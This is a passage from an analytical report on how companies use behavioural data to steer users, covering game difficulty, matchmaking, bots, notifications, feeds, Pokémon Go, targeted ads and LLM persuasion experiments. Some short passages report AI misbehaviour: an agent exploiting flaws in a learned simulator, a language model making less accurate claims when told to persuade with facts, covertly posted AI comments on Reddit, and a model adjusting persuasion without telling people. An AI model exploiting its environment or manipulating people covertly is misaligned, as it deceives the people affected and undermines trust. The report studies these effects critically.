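Game logs may be a better basis for such simulations than interviews, because they record the kind of behavior the company wants to predict. *Beyond Playtesting* (2025) describes a system that trains language models on player records from a large online multiplayer game. A separate model, trained on the game's logs, simulates the game itself. Designers can then change a price or a reward and see how the simulated players react, without affecting real players.

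The paper reports that the simulated players behaved much like real ones and responded plausibly to changes. Plausible responses may still mispredict uplift, and only a live A/B test can settle whether they do. Luo and colleagues' survey of AI for games lists validated player modeling among the areas where evidence is still less established.

### When a policy exploits the simulator

A system that searches for the most effective tactic will also find its simulator's worst errors. Luo and colleagues cite an example from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs inside a learned imitation of the shooter *Doom*. The agent discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. This worked only because of a flaw in the imitation, and it failed in the real game.

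The same thing can happen less visibly with simulated people. Suppose a studio tries 100 offers on simulated players. The offers' true effects on sales follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the simulator's errors follow one with a standard deviation of 2 points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Offers tried | Apparent effect of the best-looking offer | Its true effect, on average |
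|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 8.6 points | 1.7 points |

The winning offer is still better than a random one, so a flawed simulator can be worth using. But most of that offer's predicted effect is error. Trying 100 times as many offers raises the predicted gain by 3 points and the real gain by only 0.6. A policy that makes many moves in a row has even more opportunities to find such errors.

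Ordinary logs can make the problem worse. If a game has offered discounts mainly to players who seemed about to quit, a model trained on its logs may predict that discounts make players leave, and a policy trained on that model will avoid them. Training on records in which players were treated at random helps to prevent this. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model of trust on people whose partner paid back random amounts, so the data included responses to both generous and stingy treatment. Companies that run many A/B tests have similar records, which are probably more useful for steering than a much larger log of normal play.

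Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, partly to limit errors in unfamiliar situations. The method used by Hong and colleagues lowers the value of actions that the recordings do not support, so the policy relies less on guesses but can still combine familiar steps in new ways. Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest testing a policy on people, adding their responses to the training data and repeating the process. A popular app could do this every day, so its simulator would only need to suggest tactics worth testing. The gap between simulated and real users is therefore less of an obstacle for large companies than for a laboratory.

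### How a laboratory task differs from life

Participants in the choice task had no reason to prefer either square, so even a slight influence could change their choice. People usually bring habits, needs and opinions to real decisions, and a system that steers them has to overcome these.

Participants also lost very little money by being steered. Among people who faced the hand-written rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 cents, and the others earned about 25. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that people gave up money to follow a pattern, but few would work hard to avoid losing three cents, and someone about to spend $50 has more reason to stop and think.

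The task was the participants' only source of information, and they had agreed to complete it for pay, so they could not easily look elsewhere or leave. It ended after 100 choices. The experiment did not test whether people still preferred the same square the next day, or whether they would have recognized the trick over several weeks.

A method that works well on two identical squares could easily have much less effect on someone's diet or savings. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, which put their average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The effect of the hand-written rule was 1.16. The interventions were very different, however, and most nudges in the review did not come from an algorithm that reacted to every choice.

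Games resemble laboratory experiments more than most of life does. A game controls when rewards appear, records every choice and can respond within a fraction of a second. Many of the choices, such as which of two dungeons to enter, are nearly arbitrary and matter little to the player. A studio could give both dungeons the same total number of prizes, as the choice task required. It could still time the prizes so that most players came to prefer one dungeon, although players, unlike the people in the experiment, could quit.

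## What games and feeds have changed in users' behavior inside the app

Companies have used telemetry to change what millions of people see and have measured how much those people then played, returned and spent. The best experiments found real effects, some of them large. But several of the systems that produced them used very little data about each person, sometimes only how often the person had played that week.

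The strength of the evidence also varies. Some companies randomly assigned users to different versions. Some researchers compared behavior before and after a change, which makes it harder to rule out other causes. Others tested a system only on simulated users.

### Easier puzzles for players who were losing interest

The most informative study of a game is *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025), a randomized experiment with about 330,000 players of a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. Players match pieces of the same color to complete levels. From level 40 onward, they reach a "gate" after every 20 levels, where they must wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

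The company made the puzzles easier for people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, giving more help to those who had played less. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, the game doubled the chance that neighboring pieces would match and made special pieces 45 percent more likely. It recalculated the difficulty every midnight. About 42 percent of eligible players got these adjustments, and the rest kept the usual difficulty.

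| Outcome | Usual difficulty | Easier puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds won, first day | 37% | 51% |
| Rounds played, first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over 30 days, players with easier puzzles played on about one additional day and completed about ten more rounds, which the study describes as roughly 20 percent more engagement. Easier puzzles had a much smaller effect on whether people came back at all, at two or three percentage points.

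The company had expected easier puzzles to reduce spending, because players often pay for extras that help them through a hard level. Players with easier puzzles were less likely to use extras in any given round, but they played more rounds and were more willing to pay when a gate stopped them. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that making progress had left them eager to continue.

The change earned the company an estimated 7 or 8 cents more per player over 30 days, about four fifths of it from purchases. The estimate relies partly on industry averages for advertising revenue. A million such players would bring in an extra $70,000 or $80,000, a good return on a small change to the software, although most players spent nothing either way.

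### Electronic Arts' difficulty system

Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, described a more ambitious method in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017). EA's system chooses the difficulty that should keep a player playing longest over the whole game, whereas the usual approach is to adjust the difficulty only once she seems bored or frustrated.

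It does this by treating the game as a map of possible situations. After each round, a player may move to the next level, try the same level again or quit. The round's difficulty changes the odds of each, so the system can calculate which difficulty leads to the most total play.

Suppose a player who wins the current round will play 20 more on average, while one who loses will play 12 more. (These numbers are invented.) If she has a 30 percent chance of winning, she will play an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 12 = 14.4 more rounds. An easier puzzle with a 60 percent chance raises this to 16.8, so the system makes the game easier. On the last level, a harder puzzle could keep her playing longer, because a player who wins has nothing left to play. The system might then delay her victory, whether or not she would enjoy that.

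EA tested the method on live players in several games and observed up to 9 percent more engagement, with no clear effect on revenue. The typical gain in engagement was presumably smaller. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, extra play led to extra spending. The effect on spending probably depends on what a game sells. A game with gates can charge players for making progress, while one that sells only help with hard levels may lose sales by making those levels easier.

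### Choosing opponents to reduce churn

In a competitive game, difficulty depends mostly on the other players. Most matchmaking systems try to pair people of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), another paper from EA, proposed pairing players to minimize predicted churn instead. The paper tested the idea only in simulation, using models based on 36.9 million real matches from a one-on-one game.

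The system considers all the players waiting for a match and looks for the set of pairs, M, with the lowest total risk:

best M = the M that minimizes Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)]

The sum covers every pair of players i and j in M. The term c(i, j) is the chance that player i stops playing after a match against j, and c(j, i) is the same chance for j. To estimate it, the system combines the odds of each result with the player's risk of leaving after that result:

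c(i, j) = P(i wins) × risk after a win + P(i loses) × risk after a loss

A draw adds a similar term. The risk that a player will stop depends on their recent results. In EA's data, 5.1 percent of players who lost three matches in a row stopped for at least a week, compared with about 2.65 percent of those who lost two and then won. Among players who had won two matches, 3.7 percent stopped after winning a third and 4.9 percent after losing it. The difference in stopping rates between winning and losing the third match was therefore about twice as large for players who had lost the previous two.

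Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two matches. Cleo and Dan are weaker players who have each won their last two. A strong player beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and there are no draws.

| Pairing | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cleo–Dan (equal skill) | (2.65 + 5.1) + (3.7 + 4.9) | 16.35 |
| Ana–Cleo and Ben–Dan (lowest churn) | 2 × [0.9 × (2.65 + 4.9) + 0.1 × (5.1 + 3.7)] | 15.35 |

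The unequal matches reduce the expected number of departures per group of four from 0.1635 to 0.1535, so about 384 of 10,000 such players would leave instead of 409. Ana's risk falls from 3.9 to 2.9 percent, while Cleo's rises from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. Because the system counts only total departures, it gives Ana an easy win even though this raises Cleo's risk, and neither player would know.

In the full simulation, this method kept about 0.7 percent more players per round than skill-based matching with 200 to 500 people in the pool. With only 100, skill-based matching did slightly better. Chen and colleagues calculate that the advantage would grow to 15 percent over 20 rounds, since 1.007^20 is about 1.15. However, only about 52 percent of the simulated players continued after each round. If that rate applied every time, about two players in a million would last 20 rounds, and the 15 percent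 gain would be relative to that tiny number.

A bigger weakness is that the same churn model both selected the opponents and determined which simulated players left. The simulation therefore estimates how much a company might gain if the model is right, but it could not test whether the model was right about real people.

### Matchmaking tests with real players

In a randomized test on live players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, Activision gave skill less weight when choosing opponents for some players. Those players were less likely to return, except for the most skilled 10 percent, who returned slightly more often. Activision published the results in a 2024 white paper, *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking*, and argued that more players would leave over time, because once the weakest players leave, the next weakest become the ones who usually lose.

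Activision had an interest in this result because it was defending a system that many of its players disliked. The finding also conflicts with EA's simulation, in which random pairing kept about as many players as matching by skill. The games are very different, a team shooter and a one-on-one game, but the conflict is a good reason not to treat the simulated gains as established.

Such tests are also harder to interpret than a test of a shop screen. If players from both groups meet in the same match, an easy win for one player may be a bad experience for their opponent. The comparison can then overstate the effect of giving everyone the new system.

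*Level Up* (Huang, Jasin and Manchanda, 2019) used 29 months of records from 1,309 players to estimate whether each person's engagement was low, medium or high at a given time. Players with low or medium engagement responded well to varied scores, which the researchers took as a sign of challenge, while highly engaged players did not. The researchers estimated by simulation that an algorithm matching players to rounds according to their current engagement would increase play by 4 to 8 percent. Ascarza and colleagues point out that such observational records limit what one can conclude about changing a game's design.

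INFORMS's more recent *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes a model in which each match affects what players do next, so a system can plan matches to prevent losing streaks. The "millions" in the title come from a model, not a live test.

### AI opponents in *PUBG: Battlegrounds*

In 2020, the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds* began adding computer-controlled opponents to ordinary matches because new players were often eliminated before they had achieved anything. Players then spent 49.3 percent more time in the game, spent 27.7 percent more time playing with friends, and played 16.7 percent more matches, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, published in July 2026, reports the first two increases as about 50 and 28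 percent.

These figures come from *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu that followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020. The game didn't label the bots, so players usually couldn't tell during a match whether they had beaten a person. The researchers suggest that these wins made people more confident in their ability and more willing to join friends without fear of letting them down. The effects were stronger among novices.

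The study used a before-and-after comparison called difference-in-differences because players weren't randomly assigned to meet bots. It measured how much play changed among people after they first met bots, then subtracted the change over the same weeks among people who met none. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new map or the general effect of the pandemic lockdowns, but not influences that differed between them.

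One such influence comes from the comparison itself, because a player can first meet a bot only in a week when she plays. Someone returning after a break would seem to become more active just as she met the bots, even if they had nothing to do with her return. The *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* contain a sign of this. The share of matches that people played with friends jumped by about 34 percentage points in the week of first contact, then settled at 8 to 11 points above its earlier level. The later figures are more believable as estimates of the bots' effect.

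The researchers checked their result carefully. The two groups followed similar trends before they diverged, and earlier habits did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when. The increase also remained when the researchers compared players with similar histories. But its size depends heavily on the method. When the researchers control for the number of Covid cases in the appendices, instead of for each week separately, the estimated increase in playing time falls to about 33 percent. Another method gives a 78 percent increase in matches instead of 16.7 percent.

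Percentages are difficult to interpret because people did not play at all in many weeks. The main model uses the logarithm of playing time, adjusted to allow for zeros, so the result depends on the unit of time. If the adjustment is to add 1, going from zero to three minutes counts as a 300 percent increase when the data are in minutes, but only 5 percent when they are in hours. Without logarithms, the estimated effect was about 2.5 minutes and a quarter of a match per week. "About 50 percent more play" makes the effect sound much larger than the change in minutes does.

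The game adjusted the share of bots in each match by skill but did not otherwise tailor them to individual players. According to Dot Esports, better players faced fewer bots, though the share also depended on who was available on the server. TheSixthAxis' *PUBG update 7.2 released on test servers and adds Ranked mode* (2020) reports that ranked matches had none. Adjusting bots by skill takes only a skill rating, not a detailed model of someone's personality or mood. The true size of the effect is uncertain, but most of it probably came from giving people opponents they could beat.

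In a multiplayer racing game, replacing simple rule-based opponents with AI-powered ones reduced both engagement and performance, apparently because the competition became too intense. This was also a before-and-after comparison. Together with the *PUBG* result, it suggests that the bots' difficulty matters more than the technology behind them.

### Gifts and discounts

In *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games* (2014), Runge, Gao, Garcin and Faltings trained models to predict which valuable players were about to quit. In a randomized test, giving some of these players free in-game currency had no significant effect on how many left or how much they spent.

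The prediction did help with timing. Players responded better to messages sent shortly before they were predicted to leave than to messages sent at other times. This is why Chen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that churn prediction makes promotions more effective. Still, the gift did not persuade players to stay. Runge and his co-authors concluded that a company would have to change the game itself, and the later puzzle experiment did so with more success.

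The two experiments differ in more than the type of help, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that free currency would do little for a player who is tired of a game, while an easier puzzle at least changes what happens when she plays.

Price cuts have worked better. Ascarza and colleagues describe a large field experiment by Runge, Levav and Nair (2022) in which discounts in a free mobile game were very profitable in both the short and long run.

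### Notifications

Notifications are a simpler form of steering, because an app can send them to people who aren't using it. The language-learning app Duolingo sends millions of practice reminders a day, and *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how it chooses their wording. The algorithm learns which messages bring people back and avoids repeating ones a user has seen recently, because even a good message becomes less effective with repetition. In a randomized test against an already good system, it increased the number of daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent.

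The algorithm needed little personal information. Much of its advantage came from remembering which messages it had already sent.

Sending users fewer notifications can increase their visits in the long run. In 2022, Meta's data scientists described a long randomized test in which some Facebook users received only the few notifications that seemed most relevant to them. These users were more satisfied but visited less at first. After about a year, their visits had recovered and begun to exceed those of the comparison group. If the company had stopped the test after two weeks, it would have concluded that it should keep sending more notifications.

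### Feeds without personalized ranking

Feeds allow a more direct test of the effect of personal data, because a company can turn the ranking off. With Meta's cooperation, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election.

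Replacing Facebook's usual ranked feed with a chronological one cut the time people spent on the site by about 21 percent. Participants with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more (1.37/1.73 is 0.79). Both groups were above average because active users were more likely to take part. On Instagram the reduction was about 11 percent. Some of the Instagram users' time seems to have moved to other apps such as TikTok, so a less engaging feed does not necessarily reduce time on a phone.

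The chronological feed was still partly personal, since it mostly showed posts from friends and accounts that the user had chosen to follow. The test also removed benefits of ranking that don't depend on personal data, such as favoring posts that nearly everyone likes. The 21 percent therefore measures the value of ranking as a whole and doesn't isolate how much comes from knowing the individual user.

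*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a Spotify test that came closer to isolating the effect of personalization. Some listeners, chosen at random, got podcast recommendations based on their own listening, while others saw the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and background. The personal recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29 percent and made each person's listening about 12 percent less diverse.

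Online shops can depend on personal data even more. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on more than 500,000 Alibaba customers. When the company stopped using personal data to choose the products on its home page, clicks on those products fell by about three quarters and purchases through the page fell by about four fifths. Customers could still search for what they wanted, so the loss to the whole shop would be smaller.

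People who use a feed more don't necessarily prefer what it shows them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from their usual feed and a chronological one. Users liked the posts in the usual feed slightly more overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. When the researchers ranked the same posts by how much users said they wanted to see them, the result contained less anger and hostility. The study did not test whether people would have used Twitter less with that ranking.

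If ranking raises use by a quarter but satisfaction only slightly, people probably do not value some of the extra time much. However, nobody has shown this for the same users in the same experiment. Facebook's 21 percent and Twitter's ratings come from different platforms and years.

### Patents and systems in use

Many alarming claims about game companies rest on patents, which describe what a company might do. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarizes EA's patent on difficulty adjustment, issued in 2019. The patent covers predicting how a player will respond and selecting a "seed", a number that determines how the game generates a level. The 2017 paper provides separate evidence of use by reporting results from several EA games, but other EA games may not use difficulty adjustment. EA has said that it does not use it in the Ultimate Team modes of its football games, where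 players had long suspected hidden difficulty changes.

A better-known patent, granted to Activision in 2017, describes matching a new player with an expert who owns an item the new player might then want to buy. Activision said at the time that it had not used the system in any game. The 2024 white paper is much better evidence about Activision's matchmaking, though it comes from the company.

Sony has applied for a patent on game characters that learn from how someone plays. Kicevski (2026), in *Sony's AI Patent Could Let Bosses Learn Your Tactics*, reports that the system could track how quickly a player reacts and how often she successfully dodges or blocks, then change an enemy's behavior during the fight. This would use far more detail about each player than *PUBG*'s bots do. The application appeared in October 2026, and no announced game uses it.

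### How much individual data these effects needed

The table compares the size of each effect with what the system used about each person.

| Change | Evidence | Effect | Individual data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | Randomized | About 20% more play over 30 days | Rounds played in the past week |
| EA's difficulty system | Live test | Up to 9% more engagement | Progress through the game |
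| EA's matchmaking | Simulated | About 0.7% more players kept per round | Skill and recent matches |
| Bots in *PUBG* | Before-and-after, with a comparison group | About 50% more time, or 2.5 minutes a week | Skill |
| Free currency for likely leavers | Randomized | No significant change in churn | Predicted churn |
| Duolingo's reminders | Randomized | 0.5% more daily users | Mainly which messages each user had seen |
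| Spotify's podcast recommendations | Randomized | About 29% more listening | Listening history |

The puzzle game produced one of the largest effects using a single number that any analyst could calculate. The experiment had no group in which everyone got easier puzzles regardless of how much they had played, so even this number may have been unnecessary. Keen players might have found an easier game boring, or they might have played more too.

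A more detailed profile would have helped the company somewhat. The easier puzzles produced a 15 to 17 percent larger increase in play among people who had reached level 20 unusually quickly than among average players. If the average player gained ten rounds, these people gained fewer than two more. The difference in revenue was much larger, with people who had already spent money bringing in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player. In this game, detailed records were more useful for finding profitable players than for getting people to play. Ascarza and colleagues saw "no strong need" to target more narrowly, because the change worked so well overall.

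Personal data mattered far more for podcasts and shopping than for puzzle games, probably because there is so much more to choose from. A puzzle can only get easier or harder, and most people who are losing interest seem to benefit from the same change. A shopping home page can show only a few of millions of products, and the most popular ones won't suit most visitors. Much of the gain from personalizing it may come from showing people things they already wanted. The same records are therefore much more useful to a company with a large catalog than to one setting the difficulty of a puzzle.

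## Whether the influence reaches beyond the app

Getting someone to play ten more rounds of a puzzle is very different from changing where she goes, what she buys or how she votes. A company controls much less outside its own app, where people have other sources of information and other things to do. The clearest measurements of wider influence come from *Pokémon Go*, which got millions of people to walk to particular places, and from experiments with ads, chatbots and feeds.

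### How *Pokémon Go* attracts people to a place

*Pokémon Go* shows virtual creatures on a map of the player's real surroundings. Players catch them by throwing balls. They can restock the balls for free only near PokéStops, which are real places such as parks and churches. Other places serve as Gyms, where players' creatures fight battles that last several minutes. The developer, Niantic, released the game in July 2016 and has since sold it to Scopely, according to Parreno (2026) on the games site Gameranx.

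A business can pay to become one of these places. *Pokemon Go Will Soon Have Ads* (Addady, 2016) reported a plan to charge sponsors by the number of visits the game brought them. A year later, sponsors such as McDonald's and Starbucks were paying less than 50 cents per daily unique visit, according to Wawro (2017). Sponsorship is still growing. In July 2026, the games site Famitsu (2026) reported that about 30,000 Coca-Cola vending machines in Japan would become PokéStops.

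Niantic's *Best practices for driving foot traffic* tells sponsors how to use the system. Players get special rewards at a sponsored location, and a sponsor on the premium plan can schedule a one-hour mini-game there each month. A restaurant might choose 6 p.m. to attract diners, while a shop might choose its quietest hours.

The page also gives figures without explaining where they come from, including one that 84 percent of players have visited a business while playing. That could include players who stopped for coffee on a walk they would have taken anyway. Suppose a café pays $500 for 1,000 visits, and 200 of the visitors each buy something that earns the café $3. The café seems to have made $100, but if 60 of those customers would have come without the game, it has lost $80 on the deal.

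Zuboff used the game as an example of a company steering people for profit, but this kind of steering needs little personal data. The game needs players' locations, and the same reward can attract everyone nearby.

### Extra walking that faded within weeks

*Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity* (Althoff, White and Horvitz, 2016) used data from Microsoft customers who had agreed to share their web searches and the step counts from their fitness bands. The researchers identified players by searches such as "how to play pokemon go" and had usable step counts for 792 of them. In the 30 days after their first such search, these players walked 192 more steps a day than before, or about 3 percent more. Other people with fitness bands walked 50 fewer a day than before.

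The 50 keenest players, who had made at least ten such searches, walked 1,473 more steps a day, an increase of 26 percent. People who look up tips ten times already like the game, so this doesn't show what it would do for a typical person. The share of all players who averaged 8,000 steps a day, roughly the official guideline, stayed at 22 percent. The increase shrank after three or four weeks, although the keenest players were still walking more than they had at the start.

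Howe, Suharlim and colleagues (2016) followed the decline more closely in *Gotta catch'em all! Pokémon GO and physical activity among young adults*, using automatic step counts from the iPhones of 1,182 Americans aged 18 to 35, including 560 players.

| Period | Players' average steps per day |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before installing the game | 4,256 |
| Week 1 | 5,123 |
| Week 2 | 4,994 |
| Week 3 | 4,693 |
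| Week 4 | 4,499 |
| Week 5 | 4,108 |
| Week 6 | 3,985 |

People who did not play walked about the same amount throughout. Compared with them, players gained 955 steps a day in the first week, or about 11 minutes of walking. By the sixth week, the estimated gain was 130 steps a day, and the true gain could have been zero.

Over the first four weeks, players in this study gained roughly three times as many steps as those in the Microsoft study. One likely reason is that Howe and colleagues excluded people who had installed the game but not reached level 5, which takes about two hours of walking. The study may also overstate the increase, because phones count steps only when people carry them, and players have to carry their phones to play.

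Most other research also found that the game increased physical activity. In the review *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, 19 of 27 studies found a positive effect. But a survey of 981 people (Gabbiadini, Sagioglou and Greitemeyer, 2018, *Does Pokémon Go lead to a more physically active life style?*) suggests that the extra activity came from the exercise the game required rather than a general change in habits, which would leave players with no particular reason to keep walking once they lose interest in the game.

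### Crashes near PokéStops

The game also led to car crashes. Drivers can collect balls as they pass a PokéStop, so if people were playing at the wheel, crashes should have increased more near PokéStops than elsewhere. Faccio and McConnell (2020) tested this in *Death by Pokémon GO*, using nearly 12,000 police reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana. They compared the change in crashes near PokéStops after the game came out with the change elsewhere in the county.

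By this method, the game caused 136 additional crashes in 148 days, or 48 percent of the county's total increase. The researchers also attributed 33 injuries and two deaths to it.

Players might have driven to these places more often and played after parking. An earlier version of *Death by Pokémon GO* tested this by comparing PokéStops with Gyms, which also attract players but where it is practically impossible to finish a battle while driving past. Crashes increased significantly more near PokéStops than near Gyms. As the number of daily players fell by 62 percent between July and the fall, the estimated number of extra crashes per location each day fell by 58 percent.

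This is strong evidence that the game caused crashes, though it comes from one county. The figures for injuries and deaths are less certain because they are based on far fewer events, and in the earlier version the increase in injuries was not statistically significant. A measure of engagement can also miss this kind of harm, since a log of balls collected would count a driver passing at 30 miles an hour as a successful visit.

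### Nearby restaurants

ISB's *The Pokémon Go Effect on Restaurant Business* summarizes a study by Vandith Pamuru and co-authors of more than 3,400 restaurants in and around Houston. When Pokémon Go launched, 327 of them happened to be near one of the game's locations. These restaurants then received 5.7 percent more online reviews than would otherwise be expected, and their average rating rose by 0.273 stars.

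The researchers estimated that this could increase revenue by 4.4 percent, but they based the figure on earlier research into how ratings affect revenue and did not measure sales. *The Impact of an Augmented-Reality Game on Local Businesses* uses reviews as a proxy for customers' engagement, but people who already have their phones out may be more likely to write reviews. There is also contrary evidence from Yelp, where the number of reviews fell slightly for restaurants near PokéStops. The Houston data end in October 2016, so they cannot show whether any benefit outlasted the craze.

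### Ads matched to personality

Personal data might matter more for changing people's opinions or purchases than for drawing them to a street corner with a reward, because people vary more in what persuades them.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* with three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people on Facebook. The researchers used earlier data on which Facebook "likes" were more common among extroverts or introverts, or among people more or less open to new experiences, and showed differently worded ads to people with those likes. Ads that matched the audience's inferred personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

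A campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. A 50 percent increase from such a low rate can be valuable to the retailer even though it changes the behavior of very few people.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised the more serious objection that the people who saw each ad were not a random sample of its intended audience. Facebook's delivery system shows an ad to the people it predicts will respond. If it showed the matched ads to keener shoppers, those ads would sell more even if their wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this could not fully explain their results. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to an ad before the delivery system selected who would see it.

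The gain from matching ads to personality also depends on how accurately a company can infer personality from play logs. Suppose a generic ad sells 10 items per 100,000 people, an ad matched to personality sells 12, and a mismatched ad sells 8. If the company puts 62 percent of people in the right group, the accuracy implied by the smartphone study of personality, it will sell 0.62 × 12 + 0.38 × 8 = 10.48 items per 100,000 people. That is about 5 percent more than the generic ad sells, compared with 20 percent more if everyone were grouped correctly.

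Language models have made it much cheaper to write a different message for each group. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies in which messages that ChatGPT adapted to people's psychological profiles outperformed untailored ones. It also cites research showing that people often failed to notice personalized ads inside chatbot replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the ads.

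### Personal details in a debate with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The researchers measured how much participants agreed with their opponent afterward.

When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of greater agreement were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who did not. This means that GPT-4 was the better persuader in 64.4 percent of pairs where one side was more persuasive. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 56 to 72 percent.

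The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that GPT-4 without the personal facts did somewhat better than people, but not significantly so. GPT-4's advantage over people can be significant with the facts and nonsignificant without them even if the facts add little. Measuring what they add requires directly comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them.

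Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that comparison with many models and far more people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and those in the treatment groups talked with a language model that argued for a particular position. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained some models on these answers together with nine demographic and political facts about each person.

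| Change to the system | Additional persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained on earlier conversations | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

No method of using personal information added more than one point, but instructing the model to use facts raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

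The fourth row is especially relevant to telemetry. The system wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations with other people, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The 2.32-point gain was for open models that the researchers had prepared themselves. For commercial models, which their developers had already refined, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Even so, using records of other people's responses increased persuasion at least as much as using information about the person in the conversation.

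### Why the two results differ

The debate experiment's main result compares GPT-4 with personal facts to a human without them, so it combines the value of the facts with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the value of the information. They also had far more participants, so they could measure a small effect precisely, while the debate experiment's results are compatible with a wide range of effects.

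The conversations differed too. In the British experiments, people exchanged an average of seven messages with the model and could explain what they thought. Even a model with no profile could adapt to those replies, which probably left less for a profile to add. A structured debate gives the model fewer chances to learn about its opponent, so a few facts at the start may be more useful. Neither study tested this explanation.

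How much personal data adds also depends on how persuasive the untailored argument is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than expert humans, and the comparison included elite debaters, four of them world champions. As AI gets better at persuading people in general, personal data has to improve on a higher baseline.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four. But the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes without pay. Behavioral logs might therefore be more useful for getting someone's attention than for persuading them.

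### The missing test with real activity histories

Both experiments used survey answers and demographics, which contain much less information than months of recorded behavior. So the small gain from personal data in the British experiments doesn't mean that behavior logs would add just as little.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a language model a person's real activity history and measured how much more persuasive the model became. Research on personalization in general has been sparse. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalization.

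University of Zurich researchers came closest, with an experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and credit comments that change it. The team secretly posted AI-written comments. For some of them, a language model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history. According to draft results from 2025, these comments changed the poster's mind about 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for comments written without the guesses. Users had not consented, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish the study. The model that wrote the comments received only a few guessed traits, so the experiment did not test most of the information in the posting history.

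*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) makes fuller use of posts from the same forum. Its system searches a user's past posts for those relevant to the current argument, summarizes them as a profile, and predicts whether a comment will change the user's mind. The useful details varied between discussions, which suggests that a fixed list of traits may miss much of what matters. The study used comments that people had already written and did not test whether the system could help anyone write more persuasive ones.

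*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies a language model that adjusts its persuasion during a conversation in response to people's physical reactions, without telling them. The paper also describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated to charity. A test of activity histories would therefore need to measure what people do as well as how persuasive they find the messages.

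### Feeds and political opinions

Social media feeds use people's activity histories. When Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced Facebook's and Instagram's ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months, users' political polarization and knowledge did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

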